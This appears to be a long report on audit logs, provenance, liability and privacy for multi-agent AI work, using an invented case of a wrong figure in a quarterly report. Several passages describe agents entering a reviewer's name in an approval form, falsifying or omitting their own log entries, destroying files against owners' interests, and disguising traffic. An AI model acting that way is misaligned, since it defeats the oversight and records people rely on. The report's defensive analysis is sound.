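Small additions to existing software, called *emitters*, write an entry whenever something relevant happens. Their names for technical events include `FineTuneStart`, `DeploymentCompleted`, `ServingConfigChanged` and `GuardrailTriggered`. People add three further types through a command-line form:

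- An `Approval` authorises something, such as the use of a dataset or the release of a model.
- A `RiskWaiver` permits an exception to a normal control, for a limited time or purpose.
- An `Attestation` is a person's statement that, for example, an evaluation is complete. (Unlike attestations elsewhere in this field, it need not have a signature of its own.)

Each of these entries records who made the decision, the reason, any conditions and the supporting documents. It also records the identifier of the model, dataset or deployment it applies to, and the technical events use the same identifiers. An auditor can therefore collect every entry about one deployment and see whether approval came before or after the release. An organisation can also formally require approval before release, so that a `DeploymentCompleted` without an earlier `Approval` counts as a fault.

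Waivers are the most original part. If Ben had been on holiday, the finance director could have recorded a waiver allowing this one report to be published without Ben's review, along with the reason. An auditor would then see that the review was skipped deliberately, and why.

The design has two weaknesses for work like Ana's. Nian and colleagues point out that its event types cover the stages of a model's life, from training to monitoring, but leave out an agent's tool calls, retries and handovers. A company could add these, since the software accepts new event types. The second weakness is harder to fix. The form has a field for the name of whoever decided, and an agent that can run commands could enter Ben's name there unless the company blocks its access to the form.

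Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to show that the design works, and leave trials in real organisations to future research.

### What a hash chain catches and what it misses

The library protects its log with a hash chain, as Git does with commits. For each entry it computes

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(entry *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

The first entry has no predecessor and uses the word "GENESIS" instead. Here are three entries from Ana's case, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

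| | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21:10, research subagent opened the table of sales targets | GENESIS | a1f3 |
| 2 | 21:40, drafting subagent wrote the draft | a1f3 | 7c09 |
| 3 | 21:55, Ben's account approved the draft | 7c09 | e52b |

Suppose somebody later changes "sales targets" in entry 1 to "actual revenue". An auditor's software recomputes the entry's hash and gets, say, 98d0, which doesn't match the stored a1f3. If the forger also replaces the stored hash, it no longer matches entry 2, which still has a1f3 as its previous hash. If the forger recomputes entries 2 and 3 as well, only someone with an outside copy of e52b could detect the change.

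Replaying the chain does not by itself reveal that somebody has cut the log short, so Ojewale and colleagues go slightly too far in expecting it to. Deleting the last entry, entry 3, leaves a valid chain, just as deleting the last hop leaves a valid HDP token. Detecting the deletion also requires a copy of the last hash kept outside the log. The researchers do suggest lodging hashes with an external timestamping service as a stronger option.

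Other failures leave no mismatch. If the research subagent also opened a payroll file at 21:20 and no software recorded it, entry 2 would still follow entry 1, because the chain connects only the entries that exist. And if the subagent wrote its own entry at 21:10 and put "actual revenue" there, the library would compute a correct hash of that false statement, and editing the entry later to correct it would cause a mismatch.

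### Who should write the entries?

The obvious remedy is to have somebody other than the agent keep the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual Internet-Draft from September, propose that everyone involved record their own part. They distinguish four types of record:

- *Interaction records* contain prompts, answers, approvals and refusals.
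- *Action records* describe what happened at the point where an action took effect.
- *Delegation records* describe who passed authority to whom, and with what limits.
- *Authorisation transition records* describe changes in permission, such as a new grant or an expiry.

All records from one piece of work share a trace identifier, and each points to the event that led to it. Adapted from the draft's own sample, the file server's record of the fatal step might be:

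```
{
  "event_id": "act-31",
  "trace_id": "quarterly-report",
  "parent_id": "del-12",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-11T21:10:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": {"type": "agent", "id": "research-subagent"},
  "on_behalf_of": {"type": "user", "id": "ana"},
  "action": {
    "type": "file_read",
    "target": "finance/sales-targets",
    "operation": "open"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["ana", "orchestrator", "research-subagent"],
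  "authorization": {"scope": ["finance.read"]}
}
```

The `parent_id` points to the delegation record in which the orchestrator assigned the task. The file server independently records the request it received, so the company can compare that record with the subagent's report.

The architecture adds an independent auditing service and, for important records, a *transparency log*, an append-only register that is ideally under someone else's control. The log issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can later deny that the record existed. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the parts collude. An administrator who controls both the agents and the file server at Ana's company could falsify both logs before any receipt was issued.

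*How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), from the security blog Darinor, describes a simpler precaution. The software that runs the agent gets a credential that can add entries to the log but can't read, change or delete them. This keeps an agent from altering the log later to hide what it did, though an entry can still be false when it is first written.

Darinor also recommends saving the model's full input just before each call. A hash of the input is much smaller, but it can only be used to check a copy that someone has kept.

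### What agents record in practice

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the data programs emit for monitoring. Its basic unit is the *span*, a timed record of one operation, such as a call to a model. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* give common names to the details of an agent's work. When a program invokes an agent, only the type of operation and the model's provider are always mandatory in the span. The agent's name, identifier and version, and the conversation's identifier, belong in the span when available. Prompts are "opt-in", so they appear only if someone turns them on.

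With these defaults, Ana's company could learn that the research subagent had run, which model it had used and how long it had taken, but not what the orchestrator had told it to find. Auditors usually need the prompts, though engineers looking for a slow step don't, and there are good privacy reasons for leaving them out.

The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June and still had no official release on 21 August. Darinor advises against relying on the names for agent identity and handovers, which have changed between releases.

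A format designed as evidence would include the conversation itself. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an Internet-Draft whose second version appeared on 31 August, describes one. A signature covers the whole record, which contains the session's messages, tool calls, tool results, any visible reasoning and system events such as permission changes. The record can also list which lines of a file came from a person or an AI, much as Agent Trace does, but nobody has yet tested that part on real sessions.

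The August draft acknowledges that a valid signature shows who produced a record but not whether its contents are true, and that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. This is more careful than the slides for the IETF's 125th meeting, which promised "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

An earlier working copy shows how much the raw material varies. Birkholz and Heldt (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, based their format on 1,452 sessions from Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor:

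| Detail | Coding agents that recorded it |
|---|---|
| Type of entry (message, tool call and so on) | 5 of 5 |
| Time of each entry | 4 of 5 |
| Model | 4 of 5 |
| Identifier for each entry | 3 of 5 |
| Working folder | 3 of 5 |
| Version of the agent's software | 2 of 5 |

Cursor's logs had no times, session identifiers or model names, so the conversion software filled in a made-up session identifier and entered the model as "unknown". A converted record can therefore pass a check for mandatory fields without containing the real information. These results date from February, and any of the five products may have changed since. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a rival format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity and the outcome of each action. Mandatory fields would help only if the agents' makers supplied real values for them.

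### How long do the logs last?

Even a complete log is useless if it is deleted before somebody finds the mistake. According to Darinor, OpenAI's published default is to keep API data for 30 days, and it keeps nothing for customers on zero-retention terms. Other vendors set their own periods, and a company's own settings can delete its copy sooner. At Bashi AI, the saved transcripts covered only about the last month of a twelve-week study.

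Thirty days is short for a quarterly report. If nobody noticed the 4.2 million until the next quarter's figures came out, the provider would have deleted any copy held under that default two months earlier. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least a year, the minimum in several of the security frameworks they compared. PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, requires twelve months of logs, with the latest three immediately available. The company would have to store its own copy from the first day, because it can't ask for an extension after the provider has deleted the data. Long storage is worse for the people named in the logs, and data protection law limits it.

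### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has three articles on logging, all limited to *high-risk* systems.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their life. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Birkholz and colleagues cite the last item to support identifying actors generally, but it applies only to these biometric systems.

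Article 19 requires *providers*, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for *deployers*, the organisations that use the system at work, and also requires them to monitor the system.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but as of December 2026 none of the three articles applies.

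Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or a decision record. Some of the detail may come from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that was still a draft when Birkholz and colleagues described it in August. A provider that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply only after the EU has published a reference to that standard in its Official Journal.

### Do these duties reach office and coding work?

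Usually they don't. The Act classifies systems by what people use them for, regardless of the number of agents. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, grading exams, assessing an individual's creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. It doesn't include drafting an internal quarterly report or writing ordinary software.

If coding agents wrote a high-risk program, such as one that decides who gets a loan, Article 12 would require the program to log its own operation. It wouldn't require a log of which agent wrote which line, though separate rules on technical documentation would require the provider to describe how it developed the system.

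An office system can also become high-risk through a new use. Suppose Ana's company gave its contribution records to an AI system that rated employees' performance. Evaluating workers is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the rating system would need its own logs, even though the agents that wrote the reports would not.

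## Who answers for work that many agents and several people produced?

Suppose a bank lent Ana's company money because her quarterly report gave the revenue as 4.2 million euros, then lost some of that money once the real figure came out. The company's logs trace the number from the table of sales targets, through the agents and Ben's account, to the report Ana published. Nobody disputes the logs, but they don't show the bank who should pay for its loss.

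Two other parties were involved. A vendor developed the agents, and another firm operates the search tool, which listed the table of targets first when the subagent looked for "revenue". There are four main proposals for deciding who answers:

| Rule | Who answers for the 4.2 million | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The submitter answers for everything | Ana | Her name on the published version |
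| Each person answers for the agents they directed | Ana for the draft, Ben for the approval | A delegation chain from each agent to a person |
| The deploying organisation answers | Ana's company | Proof that the report came from the company |
| Responsibility follows causal contribution | Ana, Ben, the vendor and the tool's operator, in shares | A detailed trace, and an estimate of what would otherwise have happened |

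### The submitter and the moral crumple zone

The Linux kernel project holds the human submitter fully responsible, and medical journals treat authors in much the same way. The rule works without any logs, and the submitter knows in advance that they will have to answer for the work. In Ana's case, though, it puts all the responsibility on someone who was ill while the agents worked, and none on Ben or the vendor.

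Elish (2019) named the standard objection in *Moral Crumple Zones*. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. This protects the system and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and a newspaper soon ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator for the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that they were blamed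 while the designers and managers largely were not.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful medicine, where the blame falls on the nurse whose job has become catching the chatbot's errors. People in that position may not think to blame the developer either. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had participants oversee an AI system that gave them six, four, two or one possible interventions. Participants judged the AI and its developer equally responsible however few choices they had.

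The usual argument for making someone claim a piece of work is that otherwise nobody has a reason to check it. But someone blamed for decisions they had no room to make is in a moral crumple zone. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) accepts both points. It requires organisations to assign all responsibility to humans, but only to humans who have room to decide as well as something to lose.

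If Ana had a free morning on Monday, access to the finance folder and the authority to delay publication, it is fair to ask why she didn't compare one important number with its source. If she got back at half past eight and the report had to go out at nine, whoever set that timetable should answer for much of the error. Her name on the report would look the same in both cases, so a company that relies on sign-offs should record when the work reached the signatory and whether they could refuse it.

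### Each person and their own agents

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every AI identity have a designated human owner who is accountable for it, and warns against oversight that exists only on paper. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) places responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent. It recommends strict liability, which would make them pay even if they had been careful, so that a firm couldn't use an agent's apparent reasoning as an excuse.

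This rule is fairer to Ana, because Ben has to answer for his review agent. But different people may own an agent, configure it and give it a task. Ana gave the orchestrator a short request. Someone in IT, who may never have heard of the quarterly report, probably chose its standing instructions and connected the search tool.

Directing an agent doesn't guarantee control over it. In the case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents could be led to act against their nominal owners' interests, for example by destroying files. The study leaves open whether the owner, the user who triggered the action or the deploying organisation should answer for such actions.

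Some faults also arise from the way two people's agents interact. Suppose the orchestrator labelled the figures "verified" because they matched the table it had received, and Ben had told his agent to skip verified figures. Both agents would have followed their instructions, but neither would have caught the error.

### The deploying organisation and principal-agent law

An outsider usually finds it easiest to hold the organisation responsible. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, recounts one such case. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, without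 requiring Moffatt to show how the chatbot had produced its answer.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, examine how US law might treat more complicated cases. They use principal-agent theory, which concerns a *principal* who delegates a task to an *agent* and can't fully observe what the agent does. A principal such as Ana's company could be liable in three ways:

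- *Negligent selection* means choosing an agent without reasonable care. The company might have given financial reporting to agents it had tested only on summarising emails.
- *Negligent supervision* means failing to monitor the agent properly. More dangerous tasks require closer supervision. When an orchestrator picks its own subagents, a bad choice is more likely to count as poor supervision than as poor selection.
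- *Vicarious liability* makes the principal answer for the agent's wrongdoing because of their relationship, as an employer answers for an employee. It depends on how much control the principal has, and normally doesn't cover independent contractors.

Negligent supervision looks like the bank's best argument, since the company let one agent approve other agents' figures without requiring anyone to compare them with the source.

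The analogy with human agents is imperfect because an agency relationship requires both sides to agree, and Gabison and Xian doubt that a language model can agree in the sense required. Some legal scholars would rather treat a faulty agent as a defective product. The vendor would then usually be strictly liable, which makes sense if customers can't find or repair the defects themselves. Gabison and Xian suggest that negligence combined with vicarious liability may fit better as agents become more like services than goods.

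With several agents, putting all liability on the orchestrator would give the makers of the subagents no incentive to improve them. A court could divide the damages according to each party's contribution, but courts dislike this because the shares are hard to estimate. If the causes can't be separated, a court may impose *joint and several liability*, which would let the bank recover its whole loss from any one of the liable parties. Gabison and Xian therefore advise companies to agree on the shares by contract in advance. Their analysis rests largely on hypothetical cases and laboratory findings about how agents behave, so it can't show how courts will rule.

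Contracts also depend on bargaining power and on what each side can see. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on business platforms as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which can fully see the other's part. A large vendor could still write a contract that leaves the customer with all the risk.

Another weakness of making the organisation answer is that it settles who pays the bank but not who inside the company should act differently. The company could pay and then discipline Ana, which would put her back in the crumple zone.

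### AB 316 and chains of agents from different companies

Srinivasan, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that current rules assume a single agent with an identifiable developer, deployer and user. Her test case is a task that company X's agent passes to company Y's agent, which in turn calls company Z's. She finds that three legal doctrines fit it badly:

| Doctrine | What it assumes | Problem with a chain of agents |
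|---|---|---|
| Component parts | A manufacturer assembles a product from parts chosen in advance | The orchestrator chooses its "parts" while it is running |
| *Respondeat superior* (an employer's liability for its workers) | A principal authorised the agent's actions | No person chose or approved company Z's agent |
| Joint tortfeasors | Someone can establish what each wrongdoer contributed | Nobody may have logged what the agents passed to one another |

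Joint and several liability would make the third problem less serious, but the bank would still have to show that each party it sued had some legal responsibility for the harm.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is an early attempt to deal with AI in liability law. It created *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI did so autonomously. They may still use other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

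The list of permitted defences was a late addition to the bill, made after TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding such evidence. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), records that the Senate clarified the point on 2 September 2025.

The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable, because claimants must still prove every element of their case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had ever succeeded with the defence that the bill prohibits. If California law applied to Ana's company, the company couldn't blame the research subagent, but it could argue that the vendor had built the subagent badly or that the bank should have checked the accounts.

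Srinivasan objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of three companies loses the defence, but under the statute's wording all three can lose it at once. The statute is harder to apply to company X, which might claim that it never developed, modified or used company Z's agent because X's orchestrator found that agent by itself. The statute also leaves open how the companies should divide the damages.

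Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs of every handoff between agents, a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One possible rule would hold the orchestrator's developer primarily responsible unless it can prove otherwise. The developer would then have a strong reason to keep good logs, since it would need them to shift any of that responsibility to the subagents' developers.

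### Dividing responsibility by causal contribution

In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues propose dividing responsibility among everyone who contributed. They argue that a responsible system needs provenance with three properties, which they call jointly necessary:

- *Quantifiability*: the record supports a measurement of how much each component, and the party behind it, contributed to the harm.
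- *Traceability*: the record ties each assignment of responsibility to what the system did and what each party knew.
- *Interventionability*: the system produces the record continuously, so that somebody can stop a run before the harm becomes irreversible.

Each property is supposed to make up for a weakness in the others. Without traceability, nobody could settle a dispute over the measurements. Without interventionability, the record would help only after the damage was done. Without quantifiability, a monitor might detect a problem but couldn't link it to anyone.

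They define the causal contribution of party *p* as

κ(*p*) = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, if *p*'s decisions were removed or neutralised)

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if a reasonably informed person in its position should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Institutions bear whatever remains if they could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring, but failed to. The shares add up to 1.

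Here is the calculation for Ana's report, with invented numbers. The chance of publishing the wrong figure, given what everybody did, is 0.9.

| Party | Chance of the error with this party's decisions neutralised | κ | Foreseeable? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes | 32% |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 24% |
| The agents' vendor | 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 24% |
| The search tool's operator | 0.5 | 0.4 | No | 0% |
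| Institutions, such as the company | | | | 20% |

The percentages are less precise than they look. The 20% for institutions was a free choice, because the formula fixes only the ratios between the other parties. Shares of 60% for institutions, 16% for Ana and 12% each for Ben and the vendor would satisfy it equally well.

The measure κ can miss a contribution in the same way as the leave-one-out scores for agents. Suppose the orchestrator had dropped the word "actual" from Ana's request, and that either that omission or the search tool's ranking alone would have been enough to send the subagent to the wrong table. Correcting only one would have changed nothing, so both would get a κ of zero. Hu and colleagues want to prevent anyone who foreseeably contributed from escaping responsibility, but their guarantee covers only parties whose κ is above zero. Shapley values would handle this case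 better, though calculating them would still require estimates of what would have happened otherwise.

The researchers describe κ as a "theoretical anchor" that nobody can observe directly, but they did test whether software could spot trouble during a run. Their trained monitors predicted failures better than chance on four benchmarks. In a web-browsing example, a poorly aimed search triggered a warning about a quarter of the way through, with an estimated risk of 0.51. The researchers attribute that search to a developer who hadn't specified the limits of retrieval. Their judgement about what the developer should have done is plausible, but the monitor's score doesn't establish it.

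### Is provenance necessary for responsibility?

In general, detailed provenance is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding someone responsible. Air Canada had to pay without any trace of its chatbot's workings, and the kernel's rule requires only a name. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still identify the responsible parties when full provenance is missing. The ability to intervene helps prevent harm, but a court can assign responsibility for an accident that nobody could interrupt.

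Ana's case shows why provenance isn't enough to decide who is responsible. The company knows where the number came from at every step, but people could still disagree about whether Ana should have checked it. Hu and colleagues agree that people have to judge foreseeability, authority and obligation.

Provenance matters much more when several parties dispute the facts and want to divide the cost fairly. If the company wanted the vendor to pay part of the bank's loss, it would need to show what the subagent received and did. The same trace could clear the vendor if the orchestrator had been told to use the table of targets.

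The four rules can also work together, because they suit different disputes. The company can answer to the bank, which shouldn't have to investigate how the company is organized internally. Inside the company, a named person can answer for each report, if they have the time and authority to check it. The company and its vendors can use contracts and the trace to divide the cost. This works only if the bank knows which company to approach, as it does here.

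### Agent identifiers and registries

Someone harmed by an unknown agent on the internet may not know who runs it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an autonomous attack that year on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene, so the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

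*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each *instance* of an AI system, roughly one session with one user. The researchers compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. An instance's ID could link to its safety documents, past incidents and any instance that created it, so the research subagent's ID would lead back to the orchestrator's. The researchers recommend limited experiments, starting with high-impact uses such as financial transactions. Services could limit how often agents without an ID make requests, but should still let them in.

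An agent's identifier alone doesn't tell you which person is behind it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) add *identity binding*, which verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to licence plates and vehicle registries. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when needed, such as for legal action. In their example of a company run largely by agents, at least one human can answer for each agent. They leave the question of whether to have a public registry of agent IDs for further research.

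Staufer and colleagues examined public information about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. They found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven of the 30 published stable technical identifiers that websites could use to recognise them, and six were designed to make their traffic look like an ordinary browser's.

In September 2026 Nvidia introduced a platform with controls over agents' identity and delegated authority, according to Jadhav's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (2026). But PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in August the US government still had no unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies.

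### Incident reports

An identifier can help an investigator find the operator, but not the cause of the harm. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose that incident reports cover three kinds of cause. Applied to Ana's report, they might be:

- *System factors*, such as standing instructions that never told the subagent to confirm its source.
- *Contextual factors*, such as a search tool that listed the table of targets first.
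- *Cognitive errors*, such as the subagent's failure to distinguish a target from a result. (The term describes the agent's observable behaviour and doesn't imply that it has a human-like mind.)

A report should give the agent's exact version and describe the tools it used, with sensitive parts of the logs removed. Developers and deployers should keep the complete logs for investigators who request them. Existing public databases rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, so they rarely contain this evidence.

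Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could also report incidents involving other agents, since a developer often can't see how its agent affects other people's agents. This could produce many false reports, which identity binding might help to limit. Companies may also stay silent because a report could damage their reputation. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, would reduce that risk but make it harder to hold anyone publicly accountable.

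The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but one wrong revenue figure would be unlikely to qualify. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (July 2026) lists the proper scope of mandatory reporting for AI more broadly as an open question.

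## How much about the people involved should a record reveal?

Ana wrote to her orchestrator, "Please have a draft of the quarterly report ready by Monday. I'm on sick leave until then." The orchestrator needed the deadline, but it didn't need to know that Ana was on sick leave. Someone tracing the wrong revenue figure doesn't need to know that either, but several of the records that would help them would also preserve that detail.

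### How the sick leave could reach other people

The second sentence could spread in at least four ways:

- *Through a linked conversation.* An Agent Trace record can link a passage to the session that produced it, and Cursor also provides for a separate link to the prompt. Anyone who can open either link can read about Ana's sick leave.
- *Through a logged prompt.* If an engineer turns on prompt logging to look for a fault, the sentence goes into a monitoring system that many colleagues may be able to search.
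- *Through a handover.* The orchestrator may copy the whole prompt into its instructions for the research subagent. The subagent could then ask a colleague for the figures and explain that Ana is ill.
- *Through a published manifest.* If the software that makes the PDF includes the prompt in its Content Credentials, the bank receives it along with the report.

The company can easily avoid the first of these, because both links are optional in Cursor's format. The handover is harder to control, because the orchestrator selects what to pass on while it is running.

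### What a reader, a colleague, an auditor and a court need

| Who is asking | What they need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| A reader at the bank | That AI wrote the text, who answers for it, and whether anyone checked the figures | Prompts, and the names of reviewers |
| A colleague who finds the error | The table the subagent opened, its instructions, and someone to ask | Ana's health, and the hours Ben worked |
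| An auditor | A complete series of events, and evidence of who decided what | Usually names, if each person has a consistent pseudonym |
| A court | Names, and the original wording where the parties dispute it | Anything outside the dispute |

Ana's absence could matter in a dispute over whether she had time to check the report. Even then, the useful facts are when the draft reached her and when she had to publish it. If someone disputed the illness itself, human resources would already have a record of it, with its own access rules.

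### How often agents pass on private details

Researchers often judge such cases by *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Ana can tell her manager that she is ill without agreeing to let the bank know.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents 265 invented workplace scenarios based on this principle. In an example much like Ana's, an agent arranging a meeting needs to know that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Every task can be solved correctly without using inappropriate information.

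The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and instructed them to protect privacy. A single agent with access to everything let through an average of 36.8% of the inappropriate details. Giving each person a separate agent reduced this to 26.4% when a coordinator relayed the messages and 19.0% when the agents communicated directly. These rates count a detail if it was let through in any of three runs, so they overstate the risk in a single run.

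The results depended heavily on how closely a detail was tied to the task. In the single-agent test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent let through 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it needed. Ana's sick leave is attached to the deadline in this way. "I'm away until Monday" would have given the orchestrator the same useful information.

When Gupta and colleagues gave a mixture of private and shared memory to agents that communicated directly, the agents' messages contained fewer inappropriate details. But the share of restricted details that reached the wrong colleague rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strong the privacy instruction was.

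Checking only the finished report would miss much of this. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work on five older models, which gave 4,979 usable runs. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. The researchers counted a leak whenever one of the unnecessary fields appeared:

| Where it appeared | Share of runs with a leak |
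|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |

In 41.7% of all runs, the messages or memory contained a leak but the output did not. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this figure as the share of violations that an output-only audit would miss, which understates their result. Only 68.9% of runs had a leak, so such an audit would have missed about 60% of those.

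In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, private data also reached the system logs in more than 60% of cases for every model. The figure was 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although that model leaked least in its outputs and messages.

The definition of a leak is strict, because it includes messages between agents in the same company that no outsider reads. The rates also vary a lot with the scenarios. In a separate test of four agent frameworks without attacks, only 28–35% of runs leaked through messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in their main experiment, but 69.3% of that experiment's runs without attacks also leaked. The finding that messages leak more than outputs is better supported, since it held for all five models and all four fields of work.

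Longer conversations also increase the risk. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) paired agents with invented personal histories in 4,410 combinations of people and tasks. The agents ran on open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Leakage rose by up to three times when conversations went from one turn to six. The model that shared the most of the information its tasks required also disclosed about 4.7% of the details it should have withheld.

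Sharma and colleagues conclude that doing a task well and leaking private information go together in current systems. The newer models in Gupta and colleagues' study fit that pattern less well. When agents communicated directly, Fable 5.1 gathered more of the necessary facts than Kimi K2.5 (67.5% against 60.4%) and let through about a quarter as many inappropriate details (11.4% against 47.5%). A better model helps, but one in nine is still too many for a record that the company might send to a bank.

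### Conversations that became public

A chatbot's share button typically saves a copy of the conversation at its own web address, which anyone with the address can open. In July 2026, users noticed that Google was listing some shared Claude conversations. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports that at least 200 appeared in the results. According to Horne's *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had given search engines no directory of the links and that they became discoverable only after users posted them publicly. The conversations soon disappeared from the results, but Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that documents and other files made with Claude still appeared on the Monday after the discovery.

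Other companies had already had similar problems. Fortune's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026) mentions an earlier exposure of almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's share function gave no warning that a chat could become public, and that many users of Meta's AI app didn't realise they were posting to a public feed. Removing a page from search results doesn't delete copies elsewhere. A researcher found more than 130,000 chatbot conversations on the Internet Archive, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats*.

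Anthropic's explanation should worry anyone who keeps contribution records in a public repository, because adding a link there posts it publicly. If Ana's company added conversation links that needed no login to such a repository, a search engine could find her prompt.

Some developers publish their conversations with coding agents. A tool from Entire.io saves the transcripts on a separate branch of a project's repository and links them to commits. For the *SWE-chat* dataset, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 prompts, from over 700 public repositories whose developers had chosen to use the tool. Before releasing the dataset, they used software to remove names, email addresses, phone numbers and credentials. This made the dataset safer, but the original transcripts were already public.

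*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, includes transcripts from the same source and others that developers had added to public repositories. It assumes that the developers published them deliberately. That is fair to the person who published the transcript, but a colleague whose illness is mentioned in a prompt did not choose to make it public.

### What the GDPR allows

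The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, including an employee. Information about health has extra protection, and an employer needs a specific legal ground to use it. Several of the regulation's rules affect Ana's prompt:

- *Data minimisation* limits the company to data that is necessary for its purpose. Finding a wrong figure doesn't require Ana's reason for being away.
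- *Purpose limitation* restricts new uses. A log kept for tracing errors isn't automatically available for checking who works hard.
- *Storage limitation* means that the company can't keep identifiable data longer than its purpose requires.
- The *right to erasure* lets Ana ask the company to delete data it no longer needs. There are exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, so Ben couldn't use it to remove evidence while the bank was suing.

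None of this prohibits audit logs. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, its guidance on applying the GDPR to agents. The guidance recommends that logs contain the information essential for adequate traceability and security, use pseudonyms and have expiry dates. If several departments share one language model, it suggests that the model's own log store only the origin and type of each request. Each department can log the content separately under its own rules.

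The AEPD also recommends collecting less data. In its example, an agent that needs to know whether one employee is on an event's guest list could ask the organiser about that person instead of downloading the entire list. Ana's research subagent could similarly request a single revenue total rather than open a folder, which would leave less private material to log.

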